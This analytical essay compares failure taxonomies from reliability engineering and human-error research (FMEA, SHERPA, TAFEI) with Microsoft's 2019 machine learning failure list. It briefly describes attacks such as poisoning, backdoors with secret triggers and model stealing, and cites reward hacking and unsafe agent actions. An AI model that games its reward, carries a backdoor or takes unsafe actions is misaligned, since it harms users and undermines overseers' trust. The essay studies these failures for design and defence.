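# Taxonomies of machine learning failure modes and their usefulness for design

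## What is a failure taxonomy, and what should it do for a designer?

A failure taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting the failures of a type of system. Engineers have long kept such lists for aircraft parts, power stations and human operators. Over the past decade or so, software companies, security teams and safety researchers have written many more for machine learning. The lists differ in length, purpose and even what they count as a failure, and it is far from obvious which would help someone who is still designing a system.

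### How a machine learning model goes wrong

A machine learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, to build a model that reports whether a chest X-ray shows a diseased lung, developers collect thousands of X-rays, each with a doctor's verdict, and set up a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program feeds in an X-ray, compares the model's output with the doctor's verdict, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs match most of the verdicts. The developers then test the model on X-rays they held back from training and count how often it is right.

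A language model learns from text by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, often in a game or simulation, and a formula awards it points. Training strengthens the behavior that earned points, without giving the model right answers to copy. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as using software tools, to complete a task. Agents are now usually built around a language model.

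A good test score holds only for data that resemble the test data. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images, its X-ray model may do much worse, and the original test would not have revealed the problem. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

When a machine learning model fails, there is rarely a faulty line of code to find, because the training program usually works correctly and no person chose the model's parameters, which may number in the billions. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list drawn up at Microsoft and Harvard, describes failures that happen without an attacker as outcomes that are "formally correct but completely unsafe". Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want,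 fits that description closely. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) retell an old experiment in which a researcher bred simulated creatures for average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Ordinary bugs still occur, and Scott and Yampolskiy also include a typing error that made a game's computer opponent far too easy to beat.

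A system can fail even when no single part has failed, and inspecting the components one by one would then miss the problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of an assistant for maintenance crews. The search component retrieves an out-of-date repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it.

### Mode, cause and effect

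Reliability engineers distinguish between a failure's mode (how something fails), its cause (why it fails) and its effect (what follows). The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard for military contractors, defines all three. If a bicycle tyre loses pressure, for example, the loss of pressure is the mode, and the cause may be a nail or a perished valve. The standard also requires analysts to describe effects at three levels, which here would be a soft tyre, a bicycle that steers badly and, finally, a rider who falls off.

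Whether something counts as a cause or a failure mode depends on the level of analysis. A leaking valve is a cause for someone studying the tyre and a failure mode for the company that makes valves. Lists of machine learning failures often blur this distinction. Pan and colleagues, for example, list distribution shift as a failure mode, though by the 1980 definitions it looks more like a cause, because the change happens in the world and an observer sees a wrong output. A team that treats it as a cause will also ask which outputs go wrong and who suffers. The team cannot stop hospitals from buying scanners, but it can watch for darker images and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist.

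Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, makes a working procedure out of the three terms. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a study of whether machine learning practitioners could adopt methods from safety engineering, set it out in seven steps:

1. List the functions of the system, component or process.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
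3. Write down the effect of each mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Write down how anyone would notice the failure, and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend an action for each mode, starting with the highest numbers.

Analysts normally give a higher detection score to failures that are harder to catch. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), for example, scores "lack of detectability" on a scale that runs from fewer than one failure in ten thousand going undetected to more than one in five. Rismani and colleagues instead have the score rise with the likelihood of catching the failure, which would push easily caught failures up the list. Under the normal scoring, a failure that scores 8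 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for difficulty of detection has a risk priority number of 216. An alarm that cuts the difficulty score to 2 lowers that number to 48, although the failure is as severe and as frequent as before.

Step 2 uses a taxonomy. The Department of Defense tells analysts to check every function against a short list of typical conditions: it operates too early, fails to operate on time, operates intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output or delivers a degraded one. That list is a small failure taxonomy, and an engineer can use it with only a drawing. The standard does not apply to software. In its foreword, the department also acknowledges that the most common criticism of the method has been its "limited use in improving designs", and attributes this to analyses that came too late or were done in isolation from the designers.

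The method can be applied to machine learning, with some difficulty. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. This list fits on a worksheet, but a designer would still need to ask what makes a model unstable. Pan and colleagues give more detail, listing typical causes, warning signals and controls for each of twelve modes. For example, an agent's unsafe action may come from ambiguous instructions or excess permissions. An attempt to reach passwords or delete data is a warning sign, and the controls include narrower permissions, human confirmation and a way to undo the action. Step 1 remains the hard one, because a general-purpose language model has as many functions as its users think up, whereas a tyre has two or three. If nobody has stated the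 function, it is hard to say what counts as failing at it.

### Appearance and mechanism

People who study human error also distinguish between an error's phenotype and its genotype, terms that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel borrowed from biology. The phenotype is the error's outward form, which an observer could record, and the genotype is the mechanism that produced it. If someone sends an email without its attachment, the phenotype is an omission. The sender may not have known that the recipient needed the file, may have meant to attach it but been interrupted by a phone call, or may have tried to attach it and not noticed that the upload failed. An observer would see much the same thing in each case, but a reminder that pops up when the sender types "attached" would help only the sender who was interrupted, not the one who didn't know the file was needed.

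*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a higher-stakes case, in which physicians preparing for heart surgery had to set up an automatic controller for an intravenous drip and frequently left out one step, closing a clip wheel. The step had no visible connection to how the device worked. It appeared on only one page of a 40-page manual, the device was one of dozens to prepare under time pressure, and nothing on the machine showed that the step was missing. The omission had three possible mechanisms, each with its own remedy. Some physicians did not know of the step, which calls for a better manual or training. Others forgot it, and a checklist would help them. The lack of feedback calls for a display of the device's state or, better, a device that will not run until the user has closed the clip.

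The failure phenotypes of people and machines can be similar. Hollnagel's list, as reproduced by Bolton (2017), includes starting an action too early and starting it too late, which nearly match the first two entries in the military list for hardware. Both lists describe behaviour over time, so neither depends on the internal workings of the person or machine.

Machine learning failures can also be divided into phenotypes and genotypes. Scott and Yampolskiy include the case of an image model that reported sheep where there were none and mislabelled real sheep in unusual places. The phenotype is "wrong label". A likely genotype is that the model had learned to treat green hillsides as a sign of sheep, since most photographs of sheep contain one. Careless labelling of the training photographs could produce some of the same wrong answers. If the model had relied on hillsides, developers would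 add pictures of sheep in odd places and of hillsides without sheep. If the labels were wrong, they would correct them. Developers can't question a model about its error as they could a person, so they have to infer the mechanism, usually from further experiments.

### Four tests

What should a designer want from such a scheme? At least four things, and each of them is open to checking.

**Coverage** is whether a taxonomy has a place for failures that appear after it was written. A catch-all category makes this easy to achieve. The military list ends with "other unique failure conditions", which includes every possible failure, so a fair test requires the new failure to fit a category with some content. Later revision also makes coverage harder to judge. Siva Kumar and colleagues call their list a "living document" and promise to add modes as researchers discover them, which keeps it current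 but is no evidence that the original categories had a place for new failures.

A failure taxonomy should lead people working independently from the same description of a failure to put it in the same category. If they don't agree, the number of failures counted in each category depends on who sorted them.

**Repair.** Does knowing the category narrow down what to change?

A scheme has **predictive power** in the strict sense if an analyst can use it to identify the failures that will occur, given only a design and its task, before anyone has observed one. In a proper test, the analyst writes down the predictions first and then compares them with what users or machines actually do, as researchers have done with human error taxonomies. The test must also count false alarms, because an analyst could avoid misses by predicting every failure on the list.

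Scott and Yampolskiy's classification is a good first case for these tests, and it also shows how many ways there are to sort failures. They start from two older schemes. One, by the computer scientist Peter Neumann, sorts problems by source, from badly defined requirements to acts of God. The other, by Neumann and Donn Parker, covers techniques of computer misuse. Scott and Yampolskiy decline to call it a taxonomy because one misuse can fall into several of its classes. Their own proposal tags every failure on four separate dimensions instead of using a single set of categories. The table gives their tags for a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber, whose software classified a pedestrian as a false alarm, and for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist messages within hours.

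| Dimension | Possible values | Uber crash | Tay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural; to individuals, corporations or communities | Physical, to an individual | Social, to a community |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious | Negligent | Accidental |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, unpreventable | With some difficulty | With some difficulty |
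| Stage at which the failure entered | Concept, design, development, testing, operation, decommissioning | Testing | Concept or design |

None of the four dimensions describes what the model did. Other authors sort failures by where they occur. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) divides fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models among the model's reasoning, its input and the surrounding system. Siva Kumar and colleagues first sort failures by whether there was an attacker.

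The four dimensions do very well on coverage, because every failure has consequences and entered at some stage, but they cover rather too much. Scott and Yampolskiy define failure as a system not performing its expected function, yet they include Chinese censorship software that, as they acknowledge, does exactly what its owners intend. On agreement, they admit to "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in judging agency and preventability. For example, they tag the chatbot Tay "accidental", while Siva Kumar and colleagues use it as an example of data poisoning, an attack, and so classify it as an intentional failure. Both readings are defensible, since one is based on the developers' intent and the other on that of the users who fed Tay its lines. On repair, Scott and Yampolskiy do not recommend remedies for each category, though they hope the scheme will make them easier to develop.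 The tags are of little use for prediction, because most describe an event that has already happened and someone with only a design could hardly fill them in.

A scheme can pass one test and fail another because meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Wide categories improve coverage but make repair harder, since one remedy rarely fixes everything in a wide category. Sorting by appearance ought to help agreement, because two people can both see that a step is missing, but the drip controller shows how little that reveals about the remedy. Sorting by mechanism points towards a remedy but leaves people to argue over a mechanism that none of them can see. A scheme can also help with repair without helping with prediction. A mechanic who finds a nail in a tyre knows what to do about it but could not have predicted the day it would go in. For human error, Woods and colleagues claim only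 a partial kind of prediction, in which researchers can say what form errors will take but very little about when or how often they will occur.

A taxonomy that predicts nothing may still be useful because it gives people shared names for failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out an early version of their list with teams at Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They found that software developers and lawyers tended to think of machine learning failures as familiar software attacks, such as data theft. This leads people to the wrong remedy. In most of the attacks on the list, the attacker breaks no access rule and only sends the model carefully chosen queries, so a stronger password doesn't help. With a name for each attack, an engineer can look up how other teams dealt with it, a company can track how often it happens from year to year, and a lawyer can write it into a contract. These uses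 depend on people classifying failures the same way. If one company logs a case like Tay as an accident and another logs it as an attack, nobody can usefully combine their figures.

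## How well do human error taxonomies predict the errors an interface will cause?

In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychology graduate, joined the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory and investigated why B-17 bombers crashed on landing so often. According to *State of science*, a review of research on human error (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), he found that some pilots were raising the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The two controls had identical switches side by side, and pilots used one after the other during the busiest part of the flight. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the gear control and a wedge on the flap control, and these errors virtually disappeared. *Error by design* (Stanton and Baber) adds that he also considered disabling the gear switch after landing, so that using it by mistake would do nothing.

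Walter Grether, another psychologist who worked for the air force, studied how pilots read their instruments. The usual altimeter of the 1940s had three pointers on one dial, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. In Grether's experiment, over 11 per cent of readings from this altimeter were wrong by 1,000 feet or more, compared with under 1 per cent from another display of the same altitudes.

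In both cases, people had been blaming pilots for errors that a change of equipment largely prevented. If errors depend that much on the equipment, someone with only the drawings ought to be able to predict some of them. That requires a list of the ways people go wrong. Researchers have since written many such lists and, unusually, have also tested whether they work.

### Slips and the rules drawn from them

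In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman published one of the best-known lists of human errors. It covers slips, in which a person has the right intention but does the wrong thing, and leaves out mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by what he thought had gone wrong in the mind.

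His classes therefore rest on a theory of action in which a skilled person stores each familiar piece of behaviour as a schema, a unit of memory that can run with little attention. An intention such as driving home activates schemas for braking, turning and so on. Each schema runs when it is active enough and the situation fits its conditions well enough, and a very active schema can run even when the fit is poor. Schemas let a driver get home while chatting to a passenger, but they can also take a driver home who had set out for the fish shop. The two routes are almost the same, and the schema for the one unusual turning was not active enough at the junction.

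Norman then derived rules for designers in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). The table matches four of his error classes with those rules, following the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*.

| Slip | What goes wrong | Example | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The person misjudges what state the system is in | Typing text while the editor is waiting for commands | Show the system's state clearly |
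| Description error | The intention is too vague to single out one object | Putting the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup | Arrange the system so that different things are hard to confuse |
| Capture error | A more practised sequence takes over from a similar one | Driving home instead of to the fish shop | Avoid commands whose sequences overlap |
| Loss of activation | The intention fades before the person has acted on it | Standing at an open refrigerator and wondering why | Provide reminders |

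Norman also describes data-driven slips, in which something in the surroundings sets off an action. For example, a man standing outside a room dialled the room's number instead of his secretary's. In associative activation, one thought sets off another that the person has linked with it. In false triggering, a schema runs at the wrong moment, as when a jogger counting his steps answered "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". The summary has no separate rule for these classes, so they fall under Norman's general advice to accept that people will err and build systems that tolerate errors.

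Some of the rules are easy to apply. Holleis (2009), a university lecture on interface design titled *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, gives the example of a car whose openings for oil, water and other fluids differ in size, position, colour and the way they open, which is the same idea as Chapanis's rubber wheel. Other rules can fail. Many programs ask for confirmation to prevent accidental loss, but UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes someone who closes a document after an hour's editing, sees a box asking whether to close without saving, and clicks "Yes" without thinking, because clicking "Yes" has become a habit that captures behaviour. The general advice works better here than another warning would, because the slip is harmless if the program keeps the unsaved text.

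A designer who uses the classes also has to decide which one a slip belongs to, and that can be hard. For example, one person picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman lists this among the mode errors but says it could also be a capture error or involve a description error. Holleis and course slides from Georgia Tech (2007) put it under associative activation. All of these readings are plausible, because nobody can see which schema misfired. Norman accepts that most slips have several causes. But the choice matters to a designer, because a mode error calls for a clearer display and a capture error for changing the sequence of actions.

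### Finding errors in the structure of a task

Even a correctly classified slip has already happened. In *Errors in Human Performance* (1980), Norman complained that an existing catalogue of errors in nuclear power plants ran to several pages of categories and was "descriptive rather than predictive". He proposed instead analysing the task as well as the person.

He tried this on an office copier that worked only after the user inserted a plastic card and typed in a budget number. For each goal, he wrote down what it required, what made it possible and what side effects it had. For example, making a copy requires a card in the slot, and a side effect is that the card is hidden inside the machine. Nothing the user does next depends on taking it back. Users often left the card behind, and they also forgot originals and copies. About one in ten confirmed the budget number without checking it,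 and the machine didn't require a check.

Norman concluded that errors cluster at steps the machine does not enforce. This fits well with the drip controller that physicians set up without closing its clip, and with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where maintenance workers had closed two valves and nobody had reopened them. An engineer could look for such steps on a drawing and then, for instance, design the copier to release the copies only after the user removes the card. But Norman called the analysis preliminary, and it did not test prediction, because he had already watched people use the machine he was describing.

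### From a list to a procedure

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) is a routine for predicting errors from a taxonomy, and a newcomer can learn it in a few hours. It came out of the nuclear and petrochemical industries in the 1980s. For example, Harris, Stanton and colleagues applied it to landing an airliner on autopilot in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*.

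The analyst first breaks the task into steps using hierarchical task analysis, which sets out the overall goal, its subgoals, the operations that achieve them and their order. For the landing, this produced about 22 subtasks under three headings: setting up for the approach, lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft to land. The analyst then assigns each step at the bottom of the hierarchy to one of five types. Each type has its own list of error modes, or ways a step can go wrong.

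| Type of step | Error modes |
|---|---|
| Action, such as pressing a button | Too long or too short; mistimed; in the wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right operation on the wrong object; wrong operation on the right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong operation on the wrong object |
| Retrieval, such as reading a screen | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
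| Checking, such as following a checklist | Omitted; incomplete; right check on the wrong object; wrong check on the right object; mistimed; wrong check on the wrong object |
| Selection, such as choosing between routes | Omitted; wrong selection |
| Communication, such as talking to a colleague | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |

Next, the analyst goes through the error modes for that type and decides which are credible. Setting the airspeed with a knob, for example, is an action, so the analyst considers ten modes. A pilot might turn the knob the wrong way, and the aircraft would speed up instead of slowing down. A pilot might also enter the intended speed with the heading knob by mistake. The autopilot would then try to steer towards the compass heading with that number, and the aircraft would leave its descent path.

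For each credible error, the analyst records the consequence, the step at which the pilot could recover, ratings of low, medium or high for probability and criticality, and possible remedies. In Harris and colleagues' example, the remedies for using the wrong knob are better labels and more space between the controls, which Chapanis might also have suggested. The table closely resembles a failure mode and effects analysis worksheet, with steps in place of components. Because the error modes describe only what an observer could see (the error's phenotype), the analyst doesn't need to determine what was happening in the pilot's mind.

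The Human Error Template is a simpler method for aircraft cockpits. The analyst skips the sorting into types and checks every step against the same twelve modes:

- the pilot fails to carry out the step, or carries it out incompletely;
- acts in the wrong direction, or performs the wrong task;
- repeats the step;
- uses the wrong part of the interface;
- acts too early, or too late;
- does too much, or too little;
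- misreads information;
- makes some other error.

The final entry is a catch-all, like the last entry in the military list of hardware failures. The analyst rates each credible error for likelihood and criticality, and a part of the interface fails the assessment if an error there is rated high on both.

Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI) predicts errors without a list of error modes. The analyst draws a diagram of the states a device can be in and works out which moves between them are possible. An electric kettle, for example, might be empty, full, or switched on. Going from "full" to "switched on" is legal because it is part of the plan, while going straight from "empty" to "switched on" is possible but unplanned, so TAFEI counts it as illegal. Each illegal move is a predicted error that the designer should make impossible, in this case perhaps with a switch that works only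 when there is water in the kettle.

### How to score a prediction

Comparing an analyst's predictions with the errors that users make gives four possible outcomes. A hit is an error that the analyst predicted and users made. A miss is one that users made and the analyst did not predict. A false alarm is a prediction that did not come true, and a correct rejection is a possible error that the analyst left out and users never made. Stanton and Baber, in *Validating TAFEI*, combine the four in a sensitivity index:

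Sensitivity = ½ × [hits ÷ (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)]

Suppose a parking machine allows 50 conceivable errors and drivers make 10 of them. An analyst predicts 17 errors, of which 7 occur and 10 do not. The analyst has predicted 7 of the 10 errors that drivers make, or 0.7, and left out 30 of the 40 that they don't make, or 0.75. The index is the average of the two, 0.725.

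An analyst who predicted all 50 errors would score 1 on real errors and 0 on non-errors, for an average of 0.5. Predicting none would also give 0.5, and tossing a coin for each error would give 0.5 on average. A score of 0.7 is therefore only two-fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The index can also make a method look better than it is. In the example, 10 of the 17 predictions were wrong, which a designer who had to follow up each one would notice. The score also depends on how many conceivable errors the researcher counts. If the researcher had counted 200 non-errors for the parking machine instead of 40, and the analyst had made the same predictions, the index would have risen to 0.825, even though nobody made or predicted any of the extra 160 errors.

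### Chocolate bars and train tickets

Stanton and Baber's main experiment used a vending machine. Observers watched 75 purchases without the buyers' knowledge and recorded nine types of error. Three groups of 36 students then tried to predict the errors someone would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar with a 50p coin. All the students had a two-hour session on human error that explained slips, lapses and mistakes. One group wrote down the errors it expected. The others had another hour of training in SHERPA or TAFEI, and the researchers gave them a finished task analysis to work from.

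Both trained groups predicted more of the real errors than the group that relied on judgement, which averaged 2.8 hits compared with 4.3 for the TAFEI group. The two papers report different totals for the error types that occurred. Stanton and Baber give nine in *Error by design*, whereas *Validating TAFEI* gives eleven, although its own calculation of misses uses nine. The average TAFEI novice therefore found either 39 or 48 per cent of the errors. After two more sessions the average rose to 5.4, but by then the students had seen the list of observed errors, so the improvement is little evidence of how well they could predict errors.

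SHERPA produced more hits than TAFEI but also many more false alarms. Novices averaged about 15 false alarms each in an earlier SHERPA study that Stanton and Baber use for comparison, against 1.5 with TAFEI. Since there were only nine or eleven errors to find, most of a typical SHERPA novice's predictions must have been wrong. Stanton and Baber attribute this to caution, because SHERPA has ten error modes for every action and beginners can keep predicting errors just to be safe. They also worry that designers will start to ignore a method that raises so many false alarms. Yet the two methods differ little on the sensitivity index. SHERPA scored between 0.73 and 0.76 over three sessions, and the researchers regard TAFEI's performance as comparable.

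TAFEI predicted errors about as well as SHERPA, even though its method contains no error taxonomy. The TAFEI group used a task analysis and a diagram of the machine's states. The group with the poorest predictions had learned a classification of errors but had no task analysis. The comparison is imperfect because the TAFEI group also had the general lecture and an extra hour of training. Still, it suggests that much of the predictive accuracy comes from setting out the task in detail, and that a list of error modes is one of several ways to look for possible errors at each step.

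Results are better with experts, but very few experts were tested. In a 1996 study, Baber and Stanton compared predictions by two analysts, both already skilled in the methods, with over 300 real transactions at a London Underground ticket machine. Later accounts of that study give a figure of about 0.8 for TAFEI's validity and say that the expert who used it identified some 90 per cent of the errors. *Error analysis of ticket vending machines* began with a brief inspection of three machines at London stations, followed by long observation in two phases five years apart. The error categories from the inspection accounted for most of the differences between the machines, although some errors fitted none of the categories.

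In the Underground study, observers saw 90 per cent of the error types within the first 20 transactions and nothing new after 75, which raises the question of why anyone should be trained to predict errors. Baber and Stanton answer that their methods reached comparable results in far less time than observation. I think a stronger reason, and the only one that matters early in design, is that errors can be predicted before there is a machine for customers to use.

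### Landing an airliner

Eight engineering graduates with no background in aviation or human factors used SHERPA to predict the errors pilots would make in the automatic landing, then did so again four weeks later. Since accident reports rarely record small errors, Harris and colleagues sent a 70-question survey to pilots of the aircraft at three British airlines, and 46 returned it. They reported 57 types of error that they had made or knew a colleague had made. Almost 20 per cent had forgotten the landing gear until someone reminded them, and 78 per cent had turned the heading knob when they meant to set the speed, the same kind of confusion between neighbouring controls that Chapanis had described more than half a century earlier.

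The sample SHERPA table includes the wrong-knob error but rates its probability as medium, which the method defines as having happened once or twice. The rating should be higher, because most of the pilots had made this error. This is only one row, but it is consistent with Woods and colleagues' view that researchers can predict the form of an error far better than its frequency. Harris and colleagues aimed to identify errors and did not try to calculate how likely they were.

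On average the analysts found about 55 per cent of the errors at the first attempt and 65 per cent at the second, with false alarms on roughly a fifth of the non-errors. The paper's text puts their validity at about 0.6, but the individual scores in its table average 0.68 at the first attempt and 0.71 at the second. The validity index can give the same score to quite different results. At the second attempt, one analyst had 98 hits and 116 false alarms, another had 71 hits and 42 false alarms, and both scored 0.76. A safety regulator might well prefer the first analyst's results, as would Harris and colleagues, who argue that extra false alarms are acceptable in aviation if they bring extra hits. A small firm designing a car radio would probably prefer the second's.

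Harris and colleagues also pooled the analysts' predictions and reported 52 of the 57 errors caught, with only four false alarms and an index of about 0.9. This index is not comparable with the 0.7, because the two sets of figures evidently count errors differently. Every analyst had at least 27 false alarms when working alone, and combining their lists could not remove them. The individual scores are also based on a total of about 104 errors, not 57. Pooling probably does catch more errors, but these figures don't show how much it improves the index.

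The hit rate may also be too high because the researchers compiled most of the pilots' questionnaire from the same task analysis that they gave to the analysts. Its questions were therefore mainly about errors that a task analysis brings to mind. Interviews, observation and a space for comments added others, but if the task analysis led the analysts to miss an error, the pilots' answers could still easily have left it out too.

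*Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) reports a larger test, in which 37 student analysts predicted errors on the same kind of landing using the Human Error Template or one of three older methods. Compared again with the errors that the 46 pilots had reported, the template's predictions were the most accurate. Pooling predictions across analysts and methods gave better results than any of the older methods but not better than the template, so adding methods does not always help. The test favoured the template, because its developers had chosen the twelve modes partly from a study of pilot errors and several of them also ran the test. Success on an interface outside aviation, such as a ticket machine, would be stronger evidence.

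### Consistency and gaps

Sensitivity is of limited use if it changes from week to week. For novices who used SHERPA and TAFEI on the vending machine, the correlation between sessions was about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the analysts kept exactly the same ranking. On the landing task, it was about 0.7. Stanton and Baber call their own figures moderate and suggest that inexperience may explain them.

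For TAFEI, at least, these correlations compare sensitivity scores rather than the predicted errors. An analyst who named quite different errors in the first and second weeks could get the same score both times and appear perfectly consistent. The correlations also do not show whether two analysts would name the same errors. The predictions depend much on which errors the analyst considers credible, and in SHERPA the analyst decides this using only their own judgement and the advice of someone who knows the task.

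A list also draws analysts' attention away from errors it omits. SHERPA's ten modes for actions include leaving a step out but not repeating it. Norman saw copier users repeat a step when they placed a second original on top of the first. Even a careful analyst using SHERPA's list would have no prompt to consider this error, and could record it only by stretching a mode such as "wrong operation on the right object". The Human Error Template has a mode for repeated steps, so an analyst using it would at least have to consider the possibility. The template's catch-all mode, "other", helps much less because it does not bring any particular error to mind.

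### The case against classifying errors

Some safety researchers think classifying human errors is misconceived. Sidney Dekker argues that it relabels errors without explaining them. Saying that a pilot moved the wrong lever because of a description error replaces "pilot error" with a more scientific name, but the investigator still has to find out why the levers were so easy to confuse. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel have also objected that human error is a folk concept that people treat as a cause even though nobody can observe it.

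The objection has some force against Norman's classes, as the "Come in" example shows, but less against a list such as SHERPA's. If a pilot turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob, a colleague in the next seat can see it, and the analyst who predicts this error does not use it to explain anything. The prediction can also be proved wrong, which is rarely true of a label someone attaches after an accident. Dekker himself co-wrote the 2009 test of the Human Error Template, so he evidently thought it worth finding out whether such predictions work.

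Hollnagel and René Amalberti make a more careful complaint, summarised by Read and colleagues, that people use "human error" for the cause of an accident, for the act itself and for the harm that follows. Investigators who confuse these tend to look no further than the person nearest the accident. Even if "error" means only the act, it implies a departure from some correct way of doing things, and someone has to decide what that is. SHERPA and TAFEI explicitly define an error as a departure from the task analysis. That definition works for a vending machine but is less satisfactory for skilled work, in which people routinely depart from the written procedure and often do better for it.

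Read and colleagues reviewed the error methods in common use and found that none analysed the whole system. Nearly all focus on pilots, drivers and operators, and few consider the managers and regulators whose decisions shaped the work. Some accidents also happen when everyone does their job normally but the combination is dangerous. Checking how each step could go wrong will not reveal these accidents. Read and colleagues also fear that counting errors encourages the belief that people are the weak point, leading organisations to respond with retraining, more rules or automation.

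I find it telling that they do not conclude that designers should give the methods up.

They recommend continuing to use such methods predictively to support design, while keeping the wider system in view. This seems right, because a designer choosing between two control panels needs to know which knobs people will confuse, and an analysis of the airline's management would not provide that information.

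### What the benchmark amounts to

The successes come from a narrow range of tasks. Stanton and Baber note that in the applications of TAFEI, the user has a definite goal, the device offers a clear sequence of separate steps, and the boundary between person and machine is obvious. Most applications involve one user and one device. Stanton and Baber doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system successfully, and they leave open whether their results would hold at a larger scale.

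Within that range, people with a few hours' training can predict roughly half of the errors that users will make, sometimes more, and score about 0.7 to 0.8 on an index where guessing scores 0.5. They also raise many false alarms, particularly with SHERPA, and cannot predict how often each error will happen. Their predictions are moderately accurate and depend on a detailed task analysis as well as a list of error modes. Predicting machine learning failures this well from a taxonomy would require an equivalent of the task analysis.

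## What do Microsoft's taxonomies contain, and what did they change?

Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy starts from published research, so it has no counterpart to a task analysis. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the two years before it appeared, and Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to put the results in one place, alongside failures that need no attacker. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019), inconsistent vocabulary had made those papers less useful. The taxonomy was also meant to change how engineers work.

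### Eleven attacks

Eleven of the seventeen categories are intentional failures, which an attacker causes.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a particular answer | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the model's training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private information that the model learned from | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | No |
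| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers to queries | No |
| Reprogramming | Gets the model to do a task its creator did not intend | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Puts a deceptive object in front of a camera, such as specially patterned glasses | No |
| Malicious provider recovering data | Sells a customer a model, then extracts the customer's data from it | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
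| Backdoor | Supplies a model that misbehaves only when it meets a secret trigger | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in code that the system relies on | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues also tag each attack by whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, three standard terms from computer security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the data, algorithm or model. Integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can use it. Model stealing compromises confidentiality. In one experiment, researchers needed 1,150 queries and ten minutes to reproduce a model that sorted people into good and bad credit risks. Poisoning compromises integrity. In another experiment, researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset at a rate of 8 per cent, which changed the model's dose of the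 blood thinner warfarin by about 75 per cent for half of the patients.

The integrity tag doesn't always fit. In a perturbation attack, the attacker changes the input but not the system, so the system's integrity is intact by the stated definition. The tag fits only if integrity also means that the system gives correct answers, a broader property that accidents can violate as easily as attackers can.

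A second tag records what an attacker needs to know. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the answers, while a white-box attacker knows the algorithm or has the source code. A designer could use this tag, since hiding the source code is no defence against a black-box attack, but Siva Kumar and colleagues fill in the tag for only the first four attacks.

The access column is partly for lawyers. Siva Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who tampers with a model in a public repository. They also ask whether a developer who downloads the model in good faith is liable for the resulting damage.

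### Six failures without an attacker

The other six categories are unintentional failures.

| Failure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, and the system pursues the stated one | A large collection of cases from games |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase |
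| Distribution shift | The system cannot adapt to conditions unlike those of its tests | An agent that avoided lava in a simulation fails after researchers move the lava slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system gets an input wrong although nobody has tampered with it | Inputs that researchers find by searching for hard cases |
| Common corruption | The system cannot cope with ordinary degradation of its input | Fog, noise or a change of brightness in a photograph |
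| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | Designers prepare for a doctored stop sign and forget that the wind can blow one down |

Reward hacking and side effects come from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents. Each of the six entries in this half of the list has only a name, a definition, an anecdote and the tag "safety of the system", which doesn't distinguish them because all six share it. They have no equivalent of the attacker's knowledge or the access rule, which help give security engineers a rough profile of most attacks. It is easy to think of similar questions about accidents, such as how far conditions must change before the system fails and whether the operator would notice.

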